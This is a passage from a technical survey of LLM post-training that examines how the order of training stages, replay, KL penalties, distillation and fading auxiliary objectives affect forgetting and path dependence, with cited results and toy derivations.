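Here π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference model, and β is a constant, set to 0.3 in these runs. The reference was always the model at the start of the current stage, so helpfulness training used the original model as its reference when it came first and the harmlessness-trained model when it came second. In both orders, the final stage's loss therefore differed from the loss that a single-objective run would use.

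Two stages can produce the same margin in either order if each trains to convergence and uses the previous model as its reference. Suppose 73% of the people judging harmlessness prefer response 1 to response 2. The average loss is lowest when σ(m) = 0.73, which gives a margin of about 1 in favour of response 1. If 73% of the people judging helpfulness prefer response 2, that stage gives a margin of about −1. The margins add up to 0 relative to the original model, whichever stage comes first. If both stages used the original model as their reference, the second stage would erase the first stage's effect on the margin, which would end at about −1 if helpfulness came last and +1 if harmlessness came last.

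So a moving reference could make order matter less, even though the two orders then train on different losses. Real training needn't follow this calculation, but the results are roughly additive. The stages were short, and the two HH-RLHF datasets shared less than 1% of their prompts. The "sum" column below adds the effects each stage had when it started from the original model. For harmlessness in HH-RLHF, this is 0.925 from harmlessness training minus 0.362 from helpfulness training.

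| Dataset | Objective | Sum | Final margin if trained first | Final margin if trained last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness | 0.563 | 0.707 | 0.609 |
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness | 0.223 | 0.228 | 0.283 |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity | 3.685 | 3.776 | 3.780 |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence | 0.920 | 0.720 | 1.023 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness | 15.389 | 16.930 | 13.184 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness | 1.383 | 1.230 | 1.575 |
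| UltraFeedback | Instruction following | 14.347 | 15.114 | 15.745 |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty | 12.802 | 13.114 | 13.572 |

Every final margin is within 27% of the sum. Objectives usually did better when trained last, though the difference was trivial for verbosity. Harmlessness was an exception and did better when trained first in both safety datasets. With one seed per run, some of these differences could be noise.

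Bhandari and colleagues also measured the share of comparisons on which a model favoured the preferred response more than the original model did. This share never differed by more than 3.8 percentage points between the two orders. Adding a second objective could change it more. For helpfulness in HH-RLHF, the share fell from 66.1% after helpfulness training alone to 55.4% after harmlessness training followed it.

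Average margins can hide losses on individual comparisons. In PKU-SafeRLHF, harmlessness training raised the average helpfulness margin from 0.622 to 1.230, but the share of comparisons that had improved on the original model fell from 67.3% to 57.4%. Large gains on some comparisons must have outweighed losses on others. In HH-RLHF, when harmlessness training came second, margins fell most on the helpfulness comparisons where the model had been most confident.

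On UltraFeedback, the second stage raised the margins on both objectives, which looks like the opposite of forgetting. The objectives overlap, since training on instruction following alone had already raised the honesty margin to 7.471. But the moving reference probably accounts for some of the later increase. The gradient from each comparison is proportional to σ(−m), where m is the margin. Moving the reference resets m to 0 at the start of every stage, so this factor starts at ½. If the original model had remained the reference, a comparison with a margin of 7.471 would have had a factor of about 0.0006, and the honesty stage would hardly have changed that margin.

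To find out why earlier preferences weakened, Bhandari and colleagues compared the gradients of the two objectives during the second stage. The gradients were almost at right angles, with average cosines between −0.007 and 0.028, where −1 would mean direct opposition. The second stage's weight changes were also at right angles to those from the first. The researchers take this as evidence against direct conflict between the objectives, and suggest that drift or differences in the strength of the two training signals weakened the preferences instead.

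This evidence is fairly weak, though, because the cosines were just as close to zero in UltraFeedback, where the second stage raised the first objective's margin by 6.9 in one order and 7.8 in the other. If cosines can be that small when the second stage helps so much, they can also be that small when it does the much smaller harm seen in HH-RLHF. Even if the gradients were exactly perpendicular, order could still matter, because their Lie bracket could be non-zero.

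### What a final stage can erase

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared training methods on survey questions that divide demographic groups. One set had 200 questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans gave different answers. The researchers varied the share of training examples with each group's answer from 0% to 100%. All the models began with SFT, and some then went through DPO, GRPO or both in either order.

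Most of the models ended up more one-sided than their training data. This effect was weakest when DPO came before GRPO and much stronger when GRPO came before DPO. Only the last stage used unbalanced data, so swapping the stages also changed which method trained on the imbalance. The result is therefore better evidence about the last method than about order, and there was no joint run to compare it with.

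Another of their experiments is a better test of whether training history matters. Liu and colleagues used SFT to make eleven copies of Llama-3.1-8B with views ranging from entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic, then gave them the same final stage. A second round of SFT could balance any of them with data in which 40% to 60% of the answers came from one side. DPO on balanced data left them close to where they started, and moving the most extreme models to the middle required data with a clear majority of opposing answers. When the later training included GRPO, some models couldn't reach the middle with any mixture. The most persistent preferences came from DPO followed by GRPO, although the DPO stage in those runs had used the same one-sided data as the original SFT.

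The losses help explain the difference. With SFT, the loss is lowest when the model's answers match the proportions in the data, wherever the model started. DPO usually uses the model at the start of the stage as its reference. In that case, the loss on evenly split preferences is lowest at a margin of 0, which means no change from the starting model. The more one-sided the starting model, the more opposing preferences it takes to restore balance. GRPO depends on variety in the model's own answers. If a model gives the same answer 99% of the time, all eight samples in a group will agree about 92% of the time, and the model will learn nothing from them.

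The SFT result is mildly encouraging for a hybrid scheme that ends on imitation. But the survey answers were fixed in advance, unlike the imitation targets in amplification.

### Equal scores before different results

A model's score after one training stage can be a poor predictor of its score after the next. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, trained hundreds of models with SFT and then RLVR, and tested them on seven maths benchmarks. For Llama-3-8B, scores after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in scores after RLVR. Training on the same SFT examples for eight epochs instead of two raised the score after SFT but lowered the score after RLVR.

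The choice of examples had a similar effect. With the same SFT budget, models trained on short solutions often scored higher before RLVR than models trained on solutions of mixed lengths, but lower afterwards. In one comparison on 500 MATH problems, a model whose SFT data was more varied and unrepeated scored 5 points lower before RLVR and almost 6 points higher afterwards.

Kang and colleagues used the same RLVR procedure within each set of runs but varied the SFT stage, so total compute usually differed between runs. They also ran RLVR without SFT as the fixed-objective run. Some models improved during SFT but ended up worse after RLVR than the model trained without SFT.

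Two other measurements predicted the outcome better. One was the loss on held-out SFT examples, which rose as models overfitted to repeated data. The other was pass@64, the chance of at least one correct answer in 64 attempts. Among Llama models trained on different SFT data, the rank correlation with final performance was 0.94 for pass@64 and 0.69 for ordinary accuracy. This difference makes sense if RLVR mainly makes a model's occasional successes more frequent.

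*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) describes an extreme case in which the earlier scores were all zero. The experiment used small models and two operations on five-digit strings. One operation moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, so applying them in turn changes 12345 to 23451 and then to 53451. Qu taught some models only the first operation and others both, but showed neither group how to combine them. On 150 problems that required both operations, none of these models produced a correct answer in 64 attempts.

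All of them then had the same GRPO training. The models that knew only one operation still scored zero. Of the three models that knew both, the two Qwen models also stayed at zero, but Gemma-3-1B reached 47.6% on average over three seeds. Before GRPO, Gemma had occasionally solved 6 of the 2,000 training questions, which was apparently enough for it to start learning. The training histories differed in content rather than order, but the experiment shows that models with equal scores can respond differently to the same further training. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, only 1.6% of its groups of 16 answers will contain a success.

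Liu and colleagues found something similar with opinions. They told models to disregard earlier instructions and choose the opposing group's answer. Among models that had balanced views after two training stages, those balanced from the start switched on 58% of the relevant questions, while those that began with a clear preference for either party switched on only 5% to 7%. A model can be balanced overall because it is uncertain on every question or because its firm views cancel out, and the earlier training may have determined which.

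Further fine-tuning towards the opposing group's answers gave a different pattern. Among models that favoured Democratic answers after three training stages, it changed 28% of the relevant answers if the model had favoured Democratic answers from the start, but 83% if it had first favoured Republican ones. The comparison isn't exact, because Liu and colleagues counted any model with more than 60% agreement as Democratic, so some may have favoured Democratic answers more strongly than others.

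The training route also affected how strongly a model's preferences transferred to other models. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned smaller models on larger models' answers to maths and reasoning questions, the smaller models picked up some of the larger ones' political and religious preferences. The transfer was strongest when the larger model had gone through SFT and GRPO, and weakest after SFT and DPO, even though the models they compared had agreement scores within 0.1 of each other.

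### When further training closes the gap

In some of Kang and colleagues' experiments, training on the final objective brought different runs closer together. Qwen3-4B models had very different scores after SFT on different amounts of data, but nearly the same scores after RLVR. When the SFT data was repeated, however, the same base model performed worse after RLVR the longer the SFT stage had lasted. Kang and colleagues report the best result from at least four RLVR runs per recipe, so typical runs may have differed more.

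In *Understanding the Synergy Between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training*, Acikgoz, Li and colleagues (2026) found that some gaps closed while others grew. They studied on-policy distillation, in which a small model generates its own answers and is trained to match a larger model's probabilities for each token. Their main experiments used Qwen3-4B-Base as the student and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 as the teacher, and averaged accuracy over six maths benchmarks and one science benchmark.

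RLVR before distillation gave the student a large advantage, but distillation erased nearly all of it. The student entered distillation with 38.5% accuracy and left with 28.4%, close to the 29.2% that a student without RLVR had reached after 200 steps. Distillation was still reducing its own loss as intended, because the student's probabilities moved closer to the teacher's while its accuracy fell.

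A brief SFT stage had a more lasting effect. A student that first imitated some of the teacher's correct solutions reached 35.3% after the same 200 steps of distillation, about 6 points more than the student with no earlier stage. All three students had the same teacher and final objective. The student with no earlier stage is the fixed-objective run, though it had less training overall than the other two.

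When RLVR came last, the gap grew. Acikgoz and colleagues trained some students with SFT and others with distillation, then gave them all the same RLVR training. The two groups started RLVR with similar accuracy, with the SFT group slightly ahead on average. After 260 steps, the distilled students scored between 38.5% and 43.1%, and the SFT students between 33.4% and 36.8%. The SFT students had stopped improving by about step 100, while the distilled students were still improving, so more training probably wouldn't have closed the gap soon.

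The preparation stages used questions from the same pool, but the researchers didn't match them for compute or for the kind of feedback. The main comparison also has no student that went straight to RLVR. The nearest substitute, the student from the other experiment that had RLVR on a different set of maths problems, reached 38.5%, higher than any of the SFT students. This suggests that SFT may have limited what RLVR could achieve, as in some of Kang and colleagues' runs.

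Acikgoz and colleagues suggest that distillation prepares a student for RLVR because both train the student on its own answers. They doubt that the distilled students did better because their answers were more varied, since some SFT students started RLVR with more varied predictions than distilled students and still finished lower.

The length of the distillation stage also mattered. Accuracy peaked at about 50 steps and then declined. RLVR from that peak reached 43.1%, while RLVR from later checkpoints reached between 38.5% and 40.8%. In 260 steps, RLVR recovered only part of the accuracy lost to excessive distillation.

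## Language models that keep an earlier objective in the mix

When a later stage of training erodes earlier abilities, developers can keep training on the earlier objective as well. The new objective is then the target, the earlier one is the auxiliary, and λ stays constant. These developers want the auxiliary objective to affect the final model, whereas someone who says that a hybrid scheme "limits to" its target hopes it will not. Both need to know how much of the auxiliary objective's effect would remain if it were removed.

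### Reinforcement learning with a pretraining term

The best-known example is InstructGPT, an early family of instruction-following models from OpenAI. Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started from GPT-3, fine-tuned it on human demonstrations, and then used reinforcement learning to maximise

E[r(x, y) − β·ln(π(y|x)/π_SFT(y|x))] + γ·E[ln π(z)]

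The first average is over customers' prompts x and the model's own responses y. The reward model's score is r, and the β term is the usual KL penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model. The second average is over passages z from GPT-3's pretraining data, so the γ term is ordinary next-token training. The researchers set β to 0.02 and γ to 27.8, and used eight pretraining examples for every response.

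RLHF without the pretraining term lowered scores on several standard benchmarks, a drop often called the alignment tax. The table gives results for the 175-billion-parameter models, with a few worked examples in each prompt.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | RLHF alone | RLHF with pretraining term |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, reading comprehension (F1) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, reasoning about a passage (F1) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
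| French to English translation (BLEU) | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, common sense (accuracy) | 79.1% | 75.9% | 82.0% |

The pretraining term recovered less of the lost performance when the prompts contained no worked examples. In this setting, RLHF alone cut the DROP score from 27.5 to 13.1, and adding the term raised it only to 15.2. Human raters liked the models about equally with and without the term.

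Ouyang and colleagues also tried a stronger KL penalty instead, on the 1.3-billion-parameter model with the original GPT-3 as the reference. Even with β at 2, a hundred times its usual value, performance on DROP and SQuADv2 never fully recovered, and the reward fell sharply. Setting γ, the weight on the pretraining term, to 20 or more restored performance on both. This is probably because the KL penalty compares the two models only on responses to customers' prompts. If those prompts rarely require a certain skill, the model can lose it with little penalty, whereas the pretraining term trains the model directly on other text.

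The pretraining term doesn't fully prevent regressions either. When the researchers trained the small model for twice as long, its DROP and SQuADv2 scores started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below. With four pretraining examples per response instead of eight, the loss on pretraining text often rose during training. Using eight doubled the training time compared with leaving the term out.

### What recent recipes do instead

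That recipe is no longer used, although parts of it survive. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) uses the same kind of term in the reinforcement learning stage of Kimi K2, a large open model from Moonshot AI. It applies the term to hand-selected, high-quality samples rather than random pretraining text, and reports that this made the model generalise much better. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) computes the term on SFT data because the original pretraining data was unavailable. This protects what the model learned from imitation but probably gives less protection to skills that only pretraining covered.

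Many recipes for training models to reason instead weaken or remove even the KL penalty, to encourage exploration. *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (2025) warns that this may worsen forgetting. Forgetting might still be limited, because reinforcement learning seems to cause less of it than imitation does. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found this across several tasks and models, and so did *RL's Razor* (2025), which also found that the KL divergence from the base model, measured on the new task, reliably predicts how much a model forgets.

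Another approach is to let abilities degrade and then retrain them. *GLM-5* (2026) reports that a series of reinforcement learning stages gradually degraded what the model had learned earlier. The developers therefore added a final stage of on-policy distillation, which used the final checkpoint from each earlier stage as a teacher and drew prompts from those teachers' training sets.

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a similar remedy, a distillation stage that used the best earlier checkpoint for each category of benchmark as a teacher. Carefully ordering the reinforcement learning stages had reduced forgetting but hadn't ended it. For example, some RLVR stages shortened the model's reasoning, which could hurt its mathematics. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), DeepSeek-V4 also uses distillation from several teachers, in place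 of a stage that mixed reinforcement learning objectives.

A distillation stage like this puts the earlier abilities back into the final objective, so the run doesn't rely on the model retaining them. But the teachers come from the same run, and a different training history would produce different teachers, so the target depends on the path, as it does in amplification.

### Constant and fading weights

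Keeping a constant weight on the auxiliary objective moves the optimum, so training finds a compromise between the objectives. Fading the weight to zero restores the target's own optimum, so researchers can test how much of the auxiliary objective's effect remains there.

Suppose a model has one weight, the target loss is ½w² and the auxiliary loss is ½(w − 1)². With λ held at 1, training settles at w = ½, where each loss is 0.125. If λ then fades to zero, w returns to 0. The target loss falls to zero and the auxiliary loss rises to 0.5, so all the forgetting that the mixture had prevented now happens. But in the two-weight model of the convex theory, the target loss didn't depend on one direction, so the auxiliary objective's effect along it was permanent. An ability should therefore survive the removal of a pretraining term only if training on the reward doesn't push against it.

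*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a toy model that produces an old behaviour with probability p and a new one otherwise. If the model is trained to imitate data in which a share μ shows the old behaviour, the best p is μ. Fading μ to zero therefore moves the best p to 0, the same optimum as training on data containing only the new behaviour.

The model may take a long time to get there. If the two behaviours don't overlap and gradient descent adjusts the log-odds of p, then once the old data is gone

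p′ = −p²(1 − p)

Starting from 0.1, p takes about 10.7 units of time to halve and 92 to reach 0.01. At a learning rate of 0.001, halving takes more than 10,000 steps. If a run stopped soon after the fade, the model would seem to have kept the old behaviour even though it was slowly losing it.

The toy model has no prompts, so making one of its two behaviours more likely makes the other less likely. A language model could in principle keep both by responding differently to old and new prompts. The analysis also shows that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty can have an optimum that preserves the old behaviour. But when p is small, a batch of the model's own samples may contain no examples of the old behaviour, and training can't restore the behaviour if it is never sampled.

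No published experiment seems to have removed the pretraining term partway through RLHF and then continued training on the reward alone. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) comes closest, with a test of a weakening KL penalty. One version used a KL coefficient of β/i in iteration i and kept the original reference model throughout. Another kept the coefficient constant but replaced the reference with the current model at the start of each iteration.

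In theory, resetting the reference and weakening the penalty have the same optimum. For a reward r and a reference π_ref, the best policy is proportional to π_ref·exp(r/β). Each reset multiplies this by another factor of exp(r/β), so after i iterations the result is proportional to π_ref·exp(i·r/β), which is also the optimum for a penalty of β/i. In practice, weakening the penalty worked better than keeping it fixed but not as well as resetting the reference. The paper attributes this to each reset holding the model near responses that the reward model scores accurately. The result is modest evidence of path dependence, since the shared optimum assumes that every iteration converges, and β never reached zero.

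### A theorem about sequential DPO and SFT

Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, proved that training on one objective after another can be permanently worse than training on both. They measured each model by a mixture of the two losses,

μ·L_DPO + (1 − μ)·L_SFT

and considered T steps of DPO followed by T steps of SFT. Their theorem says that some datasets exist for which, whatever μ is between 0 and 1, the expected mixture loss stays at least a constant above its minimum, no matter how large T becomes.

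The theorem assumes a log-linear model, in which the probability of response y to prompt x is proportional to exp(θ·φ(x, y)). Training changes only the weights θ and leaves the features φ fixed, much like training only the output layer of a language model. This makes both losses convex, so the gap can't come from a poor local minimum.

The proof uses a model with one weight, one DPO comparison and one SFT example. After simplification, the losses are

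L_SFT = ln(1 + e^(−θ/2))
L_DPO = ln(1 + e^(5 + θ/2))

SFT always pushes θ up and DPO always pushes it down. The loss for an equal mixture of the two is lowest at θ = −5. If training starts at θ = 0, DPO eventually drives θ well below −10. The SFT gradient is then steep enough to push θ back to 0 or above, and the run ends there, with the mixture loss more than 0.25 above its minimum.

Fernando and colleagues measure the gap against the mixture, and the gap is large because the second stage erases the first so thoroughly, so this isn't a result about path dependence. Suppose each stage lasts for 1,000 units of time with very small steps. DPO takes θ to about −21, and SFT brings it back up to 10.9, compared with 11.0 for a run with SFT alone. The SFT losses are 0.0043 and 0.0041 respectively, so the sequential run optimises its last objective almost as well as if DPO had never happened. That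 would be desirable in a scheme meant to converge to its final objective.

### Alternating between the two objectives

Computing both losses at every step takes a lot of compute, so Fernando and colleagues propose ALRIGHT, a form of joint training that updates on DPO with probability μ at each step and on SFT otherwise. The average update is the gradient of the mixture, and for the log-linear model the expected gap shrinks at least as fast as a multiple of ln(T)/√T. A variant called MAXRIGHT updates on whichever objective is further from its best value, after weighting by μ and 1 − μ. It requires estimating those best values beforehand, and in the experiments it compared the two losses only every ten steps.

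They tested these methods on Pythia-1B and Llama-3-8B, using LoRA. The preference data were human comparisons of chatbot responses, and the SFT data were answers written by GPT-4. On Pythia, when DPO came first, the sequential models favoured SFT even after five epochs of DPO and only one of SFT. With the order reversed, sequential training did better than the joint methods on the DPO loss, as the theorem's example would suggest.

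The sequential Llama runs did SFT, then DPO. The table gives each model's win rate against the preferred responses in the preference data, as judged by GPT-4-Turbo, and its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The percentages at the top are DPO's share of the training. "Mix" computes both losses at every step.

| Method | Win rate, 25% | Win rate, 50% | Win rate, 75% | MMLU, 25% | MMLU, 50% | MMLU, 75% |
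|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 57.2 | 65.6 | 59.4 | 73.2 | 72.8 | 72.7 |
| Mix | 81.9 | 84.2 | 88.4 | 73.5 | 73.4 | 72.3 |
| ALRIGHT | 88.3 | 85.8 | 87.3 | 74.7 | 72.7 | 75.5 |
| MAXRIGHT | 86.6 | 86.1 | 83.8 | 72.4 | 73.4 | 74.2 |

The joint methods clearly have higher win rates. The MMLU results are mixed, with joint training ahead in six of the nine comparisons and never by more than 2.8 points. Mix took up to 58% longer than sequential training, while the alternating methods added little time.

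The sequential models had the lowest win rates, even though they were trained with DPO last and the test prompts came from the DPO dataset. The win rate must therefore depend on more than the DPO loss. The SFT answers came from GPT-4 and the judge was a close relative of GPT-4, so the joint models may have won partly because they retained the style of their SFT data. One sequential model, asked what goes in a tackle box, began its answer, "Lures for fish. And stuff. Hooks." The runs could also differ in length, because Fernando and colleagues let the joint runs, but not the sequential ones, stop early once they had reached a good enough trade-off.

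### How much old data is enough

Replay is the simplest way to keep an earlier objective when both stages use next-token training. In continued pretraining, for instance, a developer trains an existing language model on a large new body of text, perhaps from one specialised field, and mixes in some of the model's original training data.

*Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) reports that replaying pretraining data as 1% of the fine-tuning mix is enough to reduce forgetting significantly. A short fine-tuning run needs very few distinct pretraining tokens for this, although more of them help. *Domain-Adaptive Continued Pre-Training of Small Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work by Ibrahim and colleagues for a similar range of 1% to 5%.

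Larger shares of replay reduce forgetting more but usually slow learning of the new material, as expected when a constant weight moves the optimum. *Replay on Demand* (2026) studied this trade-off in continued pretraining and found that the best share depended on the setting. Its method adjusts the amount of replay during training, so no share has to be chosen in advance, and it matched or beat the fixed shares.

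Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that replay can also improve performance on the new task, so there is sometimes no trade-off. Replay made the target data up to 2.06 times as efficient. Both replay and introducing the target data earlier significantly reduced forgetting of general web text.

*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) provides a stricter test by comparing replay with training a new model that sees both ordinary and specialised data from the start of pretraining. The models trained this way outperformed continued pretraining at every replay setting, and their advantage was largest when ordinary pretraining data contained little about the field. Replay may therefore preserve old knowledge without producing the same model as joint training. Even if two models both finish training on a mixture of old and new text, they can differ because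 of when the new text was introduced.

Generated text can replace the old data. In a toy experiment in *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), the model generated its own replay examples before moving on, which eliminated forgetting. In more realistic tests, the best method penalised changes in the model's predictions on replay data, real or generated. This is a KL penalty like the one that failed for InstructGPT, but applied to the old data instead of the new prompts. Ordinary next-token training on the replay data did almost as well.

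Replay can also fail to fully preserve an ability. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) compared models that had seen each worked solution to a reasoning problem once with "drilled" models that had seen the same solutions repeatedly. In one experiment, 60 updates of later training on general instructions lowered the drilled model's score by 6.9 points more than the other model's. A small amount of replay removed this extra loss. In two harsher tests, the same amount only reduced the drilled model's loss, while the model that had seen each solution once lost nothing even without replay. How well a model retains an ability after training on it ends seems to depend partly on how the model acquired it.

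### Replay within reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model can forget even when the questions and the objective never change, because it trains on its own shifting answers. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (Shen, Milani and colleagues, 2026) isolated this effect by saving the successful answers from a reinforcement learning run and using them for SFT. One copy of the base model was trained on the answers in their original order, and another on the same answers shuffled.

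Both copies made a single pass through the same answers with the same settings. On programming problems, Llama-3.2-3B reached 53.2% accuracy with the original order and 57.0% with the shuffled order. With 64 attempts per problem, it reached 71.2% and 77.6%. The shuffled run had the higher 64-attempt score in five of the six combinations of model and task. The original order ended on a different part of the data, as in the runs on English and Russian text, so later training might have reduced the gap.

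Shuffling isn't possible while a reinforcement learning run is still producing its answers, so Shen and colleagues added replay instead. At each step, the model also imitated some of its own earlier successes, with a constant weight of 0.1. They measured forgetting as each test question's best success rate at any checkpoint so far minus its current rate. For Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics, replay reduced average forgetting from 17.5 points to 4.5. The best rates rose less with replay (22.1 points instead of 28.2), but final accuracy was higher (41.3% instead of 34.4%).

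On arithmetic puzzles in which letters stand for digits, replay raised accuracy from 31.8% to 58.6%. Without replay, the model stopped producing correct answers to puzzles it had solved before. GRPO then had nothing to reinforce, so the model couldn't relearn them. Fading out replay is therefore risky in reinforcement learning, because if an ability disappears after the fade, the target objective may be unable to bring it back, even when recovering it would increase the reward.

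A KL penalty was less reliable than replay because it ties the model to its starting point and so doesn't protect abilities gained during reinforcement learning. It preserved most of the base model's programming ability, which was already broad. But at high learning rates on mathematics, it didn't consistently prevent the run from collapsing, whereas replay did.

Average scores can hide this kind of forgetting. In *CFA*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models with reinforcement learning in one domain at a time and tested them on many others. Some benchmark scores fell by as much as 67% while the average stayed flat, because other scores rose. With each existing defence they tested, including replay and KL penalties, the score on some benchmark still fell by at least 36%.

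Their own method constrains the model's behaviour on strings of random tokens, and its worst losses ranged from 0.1% to 9.1%. The random strings worked at least as well as a curated set of real examples. Ouyang and colleagues, by contrast, had concluded that the pretraining data was critical for repairing InstructGPT's losses. Perhaps having some constraint outside the new task's prompts matters more than the pretraining data itself, though the two studies differ too much to settle this.

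### Averaging weights after or during training

Weight averaging needs no old data. The developer uses weights somewhere between those of the model before RLHF and those of the model after it. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) links the success of such methods to the tendency of related models to lie in a shared low-loss region.

Averaging the weights of models trained separately on each objective only approximates joint training. Suppose the new objective is 2w², with its minimum at 0, and the old one is ½(w − 1)², with its minimum at 1. Averaging the minima gives w = 0.5, where the total loss is 0.625. Joint training that weights the losses equally ends at w = 0.2, where the total is 0.4. The average does worse because it ignores how steeply each loss rises around its minimum.

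*Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment* (2024) builds merging into every training step, which reduced the alignment tax more than regularisation or merging after training. In one experiment, the researchers trained Qwen1.5-7B-Chat using DPO with β at only 0.001, so that almost nothing else held it near its starting point. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell to 6.25 with the ordinary optimiser but stayed above the starting model's 6.9 with online merging. The earlier model influences every step, so this method too is closer to a constant auxiliary weight than to a fading one.

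### Drift back towards pretraining behaviour

Keeping the pretraining objective can also bring back behavior that RLHF was meant to change. Ouyang and colleagues tested their models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Among the 1.3-billion-parameter models, GPT-3 gave true answers 31% of the time and the model with RLHF alone 55%, but adding the pretraining term lowered this to 30%. The largest model kept most of its improvement. GPT-3 gave true answers 28% of the time at that size, the model with RLHF alone 76%, and the model with the pretraining term 71%.

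Two tests of social bias gave a similar result. They measure how evenly a model divides its probability between two versions of a sentence, such as one with "he" and one with "she", and a score of 1 means an even split. The largest GPT-3 scored 0.735 and 0.410. RLHF alone lowered the scores to 0.618 and 0.326, and adding the pretraining term brought them back to 0.737 and 0.413, almost exactly GPT-3's level. The return was an improvement in this case, but the pretraining term pulls a model toward its earlier behavior whether or not that behavior is desirable.

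It is less clear whether aligned models drift back toward their pretrained behavior when later training contains no pretraining text. Fernando and colleagues saw the DPO loss rise during SFT, so fine-tuning can weaken what a model learned from preferences. But a model can lose what it learned without becoming more like its pretrained version. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to compare the model's outputs with the pretrained model's as fine-tuning continues.

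## Methods designed to fade out a helper objective

A few of the training methods designed to fade out a helper objective come with a proof about where training ends. For most, the only evidence is a comparison of scores with a run trained on the target alone. Some designers want the helper only to speed up training, while others hope for a model that training on the target alone would never have produced.

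### An expert who gives up the controls

Imitation learning trains a policy, a rule that chooses an action in each state, to copy an expert. If all the training states come from the expert's attempts, the policy never learns what to do after its own mistakes. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a sequence-prediction example of how errors compound. Under the formula it gives, a model that errs 1% of the time after a correct history makes about 29 mistakes in 100 steps when it relies on its own earlier predictions.

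Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. Round i goes like this:

1. The expert chooses each action with probability β_i, and the current policy chooses the rest.
2. The expert labels every state that came up with the action it would have taken there, and these examples join the dataset.
3. A new policy trains on the whole dataset, including the examples from earlier rounds.

After N rounds, the experimenter keeps whichever policy does best in a validation test.

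Here β fades instead of λ. The loss always measures agreement with the expert, and the schedule changes only whose actions determine which states appear. Usually β is 1 in the first round, then either shrinks by a constant factor each round or drops immediately to 0. Old examples stay in the dataset, so the expert's influence on it fades more slowly than β. If β drops to 0 after the first of 20 equally sized rounds, 5% of the final dataset still comes from the expert's own attempts.

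The guarantee relies on a property called no regret. Over N rounds, the average loss of the policies is at most γ_N above that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight, and γ_N shrinks to zero. Training on all the data so far has this property if the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at least as fast as some parabola in every direction. Let ε_N be the average loss of that best policy over the states from all N rounds, T the number of steps in an attempt, and ℓ_max the largest possible loss. Then at least one policy in the sequence, acting alone, has an average loss of at most

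ε_N + γ_N + (2ℓ_max/N)·(n + T·Σ_{i>n} β_i)

where n is the number of rounds with β_i above 1/T. The last term is the price of the expert's help. The policy trains on states that the two reached together but must later act alone, and the expert takes at least one action in an attempt with probability at most Tβ_i.

With T = 100, N = 1,000 and ℓ_max = 1, this term in the bound is 0.002 if the expert acts only in the first round, 0.017 if β halves every round, and 0.107 if β falls by 10% every round. All three values tend to zero as N grows. The theorem requires only that the average of β over the rounds tends to zero, so any such fade has the same form of guarantee in the limit.

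That guarantee concerns only performance, so many different endpoints can satisfy it. It applies to some policy in the sequence, not necessarily the last, so it doesn't imply that the policies converge. The benchmark ε_N also depends on which states were encountered, and therefore on the schedule. Ross and colleagues note that the overall problem is non-convex even when the loss in each state is convex, because the policy affects which states it will face.

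Suppose an expert driver always passes a rock on the left. In one run, early policies drift to the right of the rock, and the expert's labels teach later policies how to steer from there. In another run, the expert drives during those rounds, and the car never goes right. Both final policies can copy the expert perfectly on the left-hand route, so they have equal loss on the states they normally visit. But they behave differently off-distribution, because only the first has learned what to do if something pushes the car to the right.

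The schedule made a modest difference in the experiments. In a simulated version of *Super Mario Bros.* with stages about 4,200 units long, Mario travelled an average of 3,030 units when β halved each round and 2,980 when the expert acted only in the first round. Ross and colleagues suggest that without help, much of the early data showed Mario stuck in one place, while an expert who occasionally freed him produced more varied examples. When β fell by only 10% a round, learning was slower, and scores were still rising when the experiment ended after 20 rounds.

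### A fade towards the wrong optimum

Text generation has the same problem of compounding errors. A language model trains on real passages, but when it writes, it has to continue its own words. *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) proposed replacing more and more of the real words in the training context with the model's own. The method improved results on several tasks and contributed to the winning entry in a 2015 image captioning competition.

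Scheduled sampling looks a lot like DAgger, but the labels are different. In DAgger, an expert labels the states that the learner reaches with the right action. Scheduled sampling has no expert. *Parallel Scheduled Sampling* (2019) describes an algorithm in which the target is still the next word of the original sentence, even though the words before it may have changed.

Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, proved that this gives the method the wrong optimum. Consider sequences of two symbols. Let P be the true distribution, Q the model's, and ε the probability of keeping the real first symbol, which falls from 1 to 0 during training. With unlimited data, the method minimises

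KL[P₁‖Q₁] + ε·E_{z∼P₁} KL[P(x₂|z)‖Q(x₂|z)] + (1 − ε)·E_{z∼Q₁} KL[P₂‖Q(x₂|z)]

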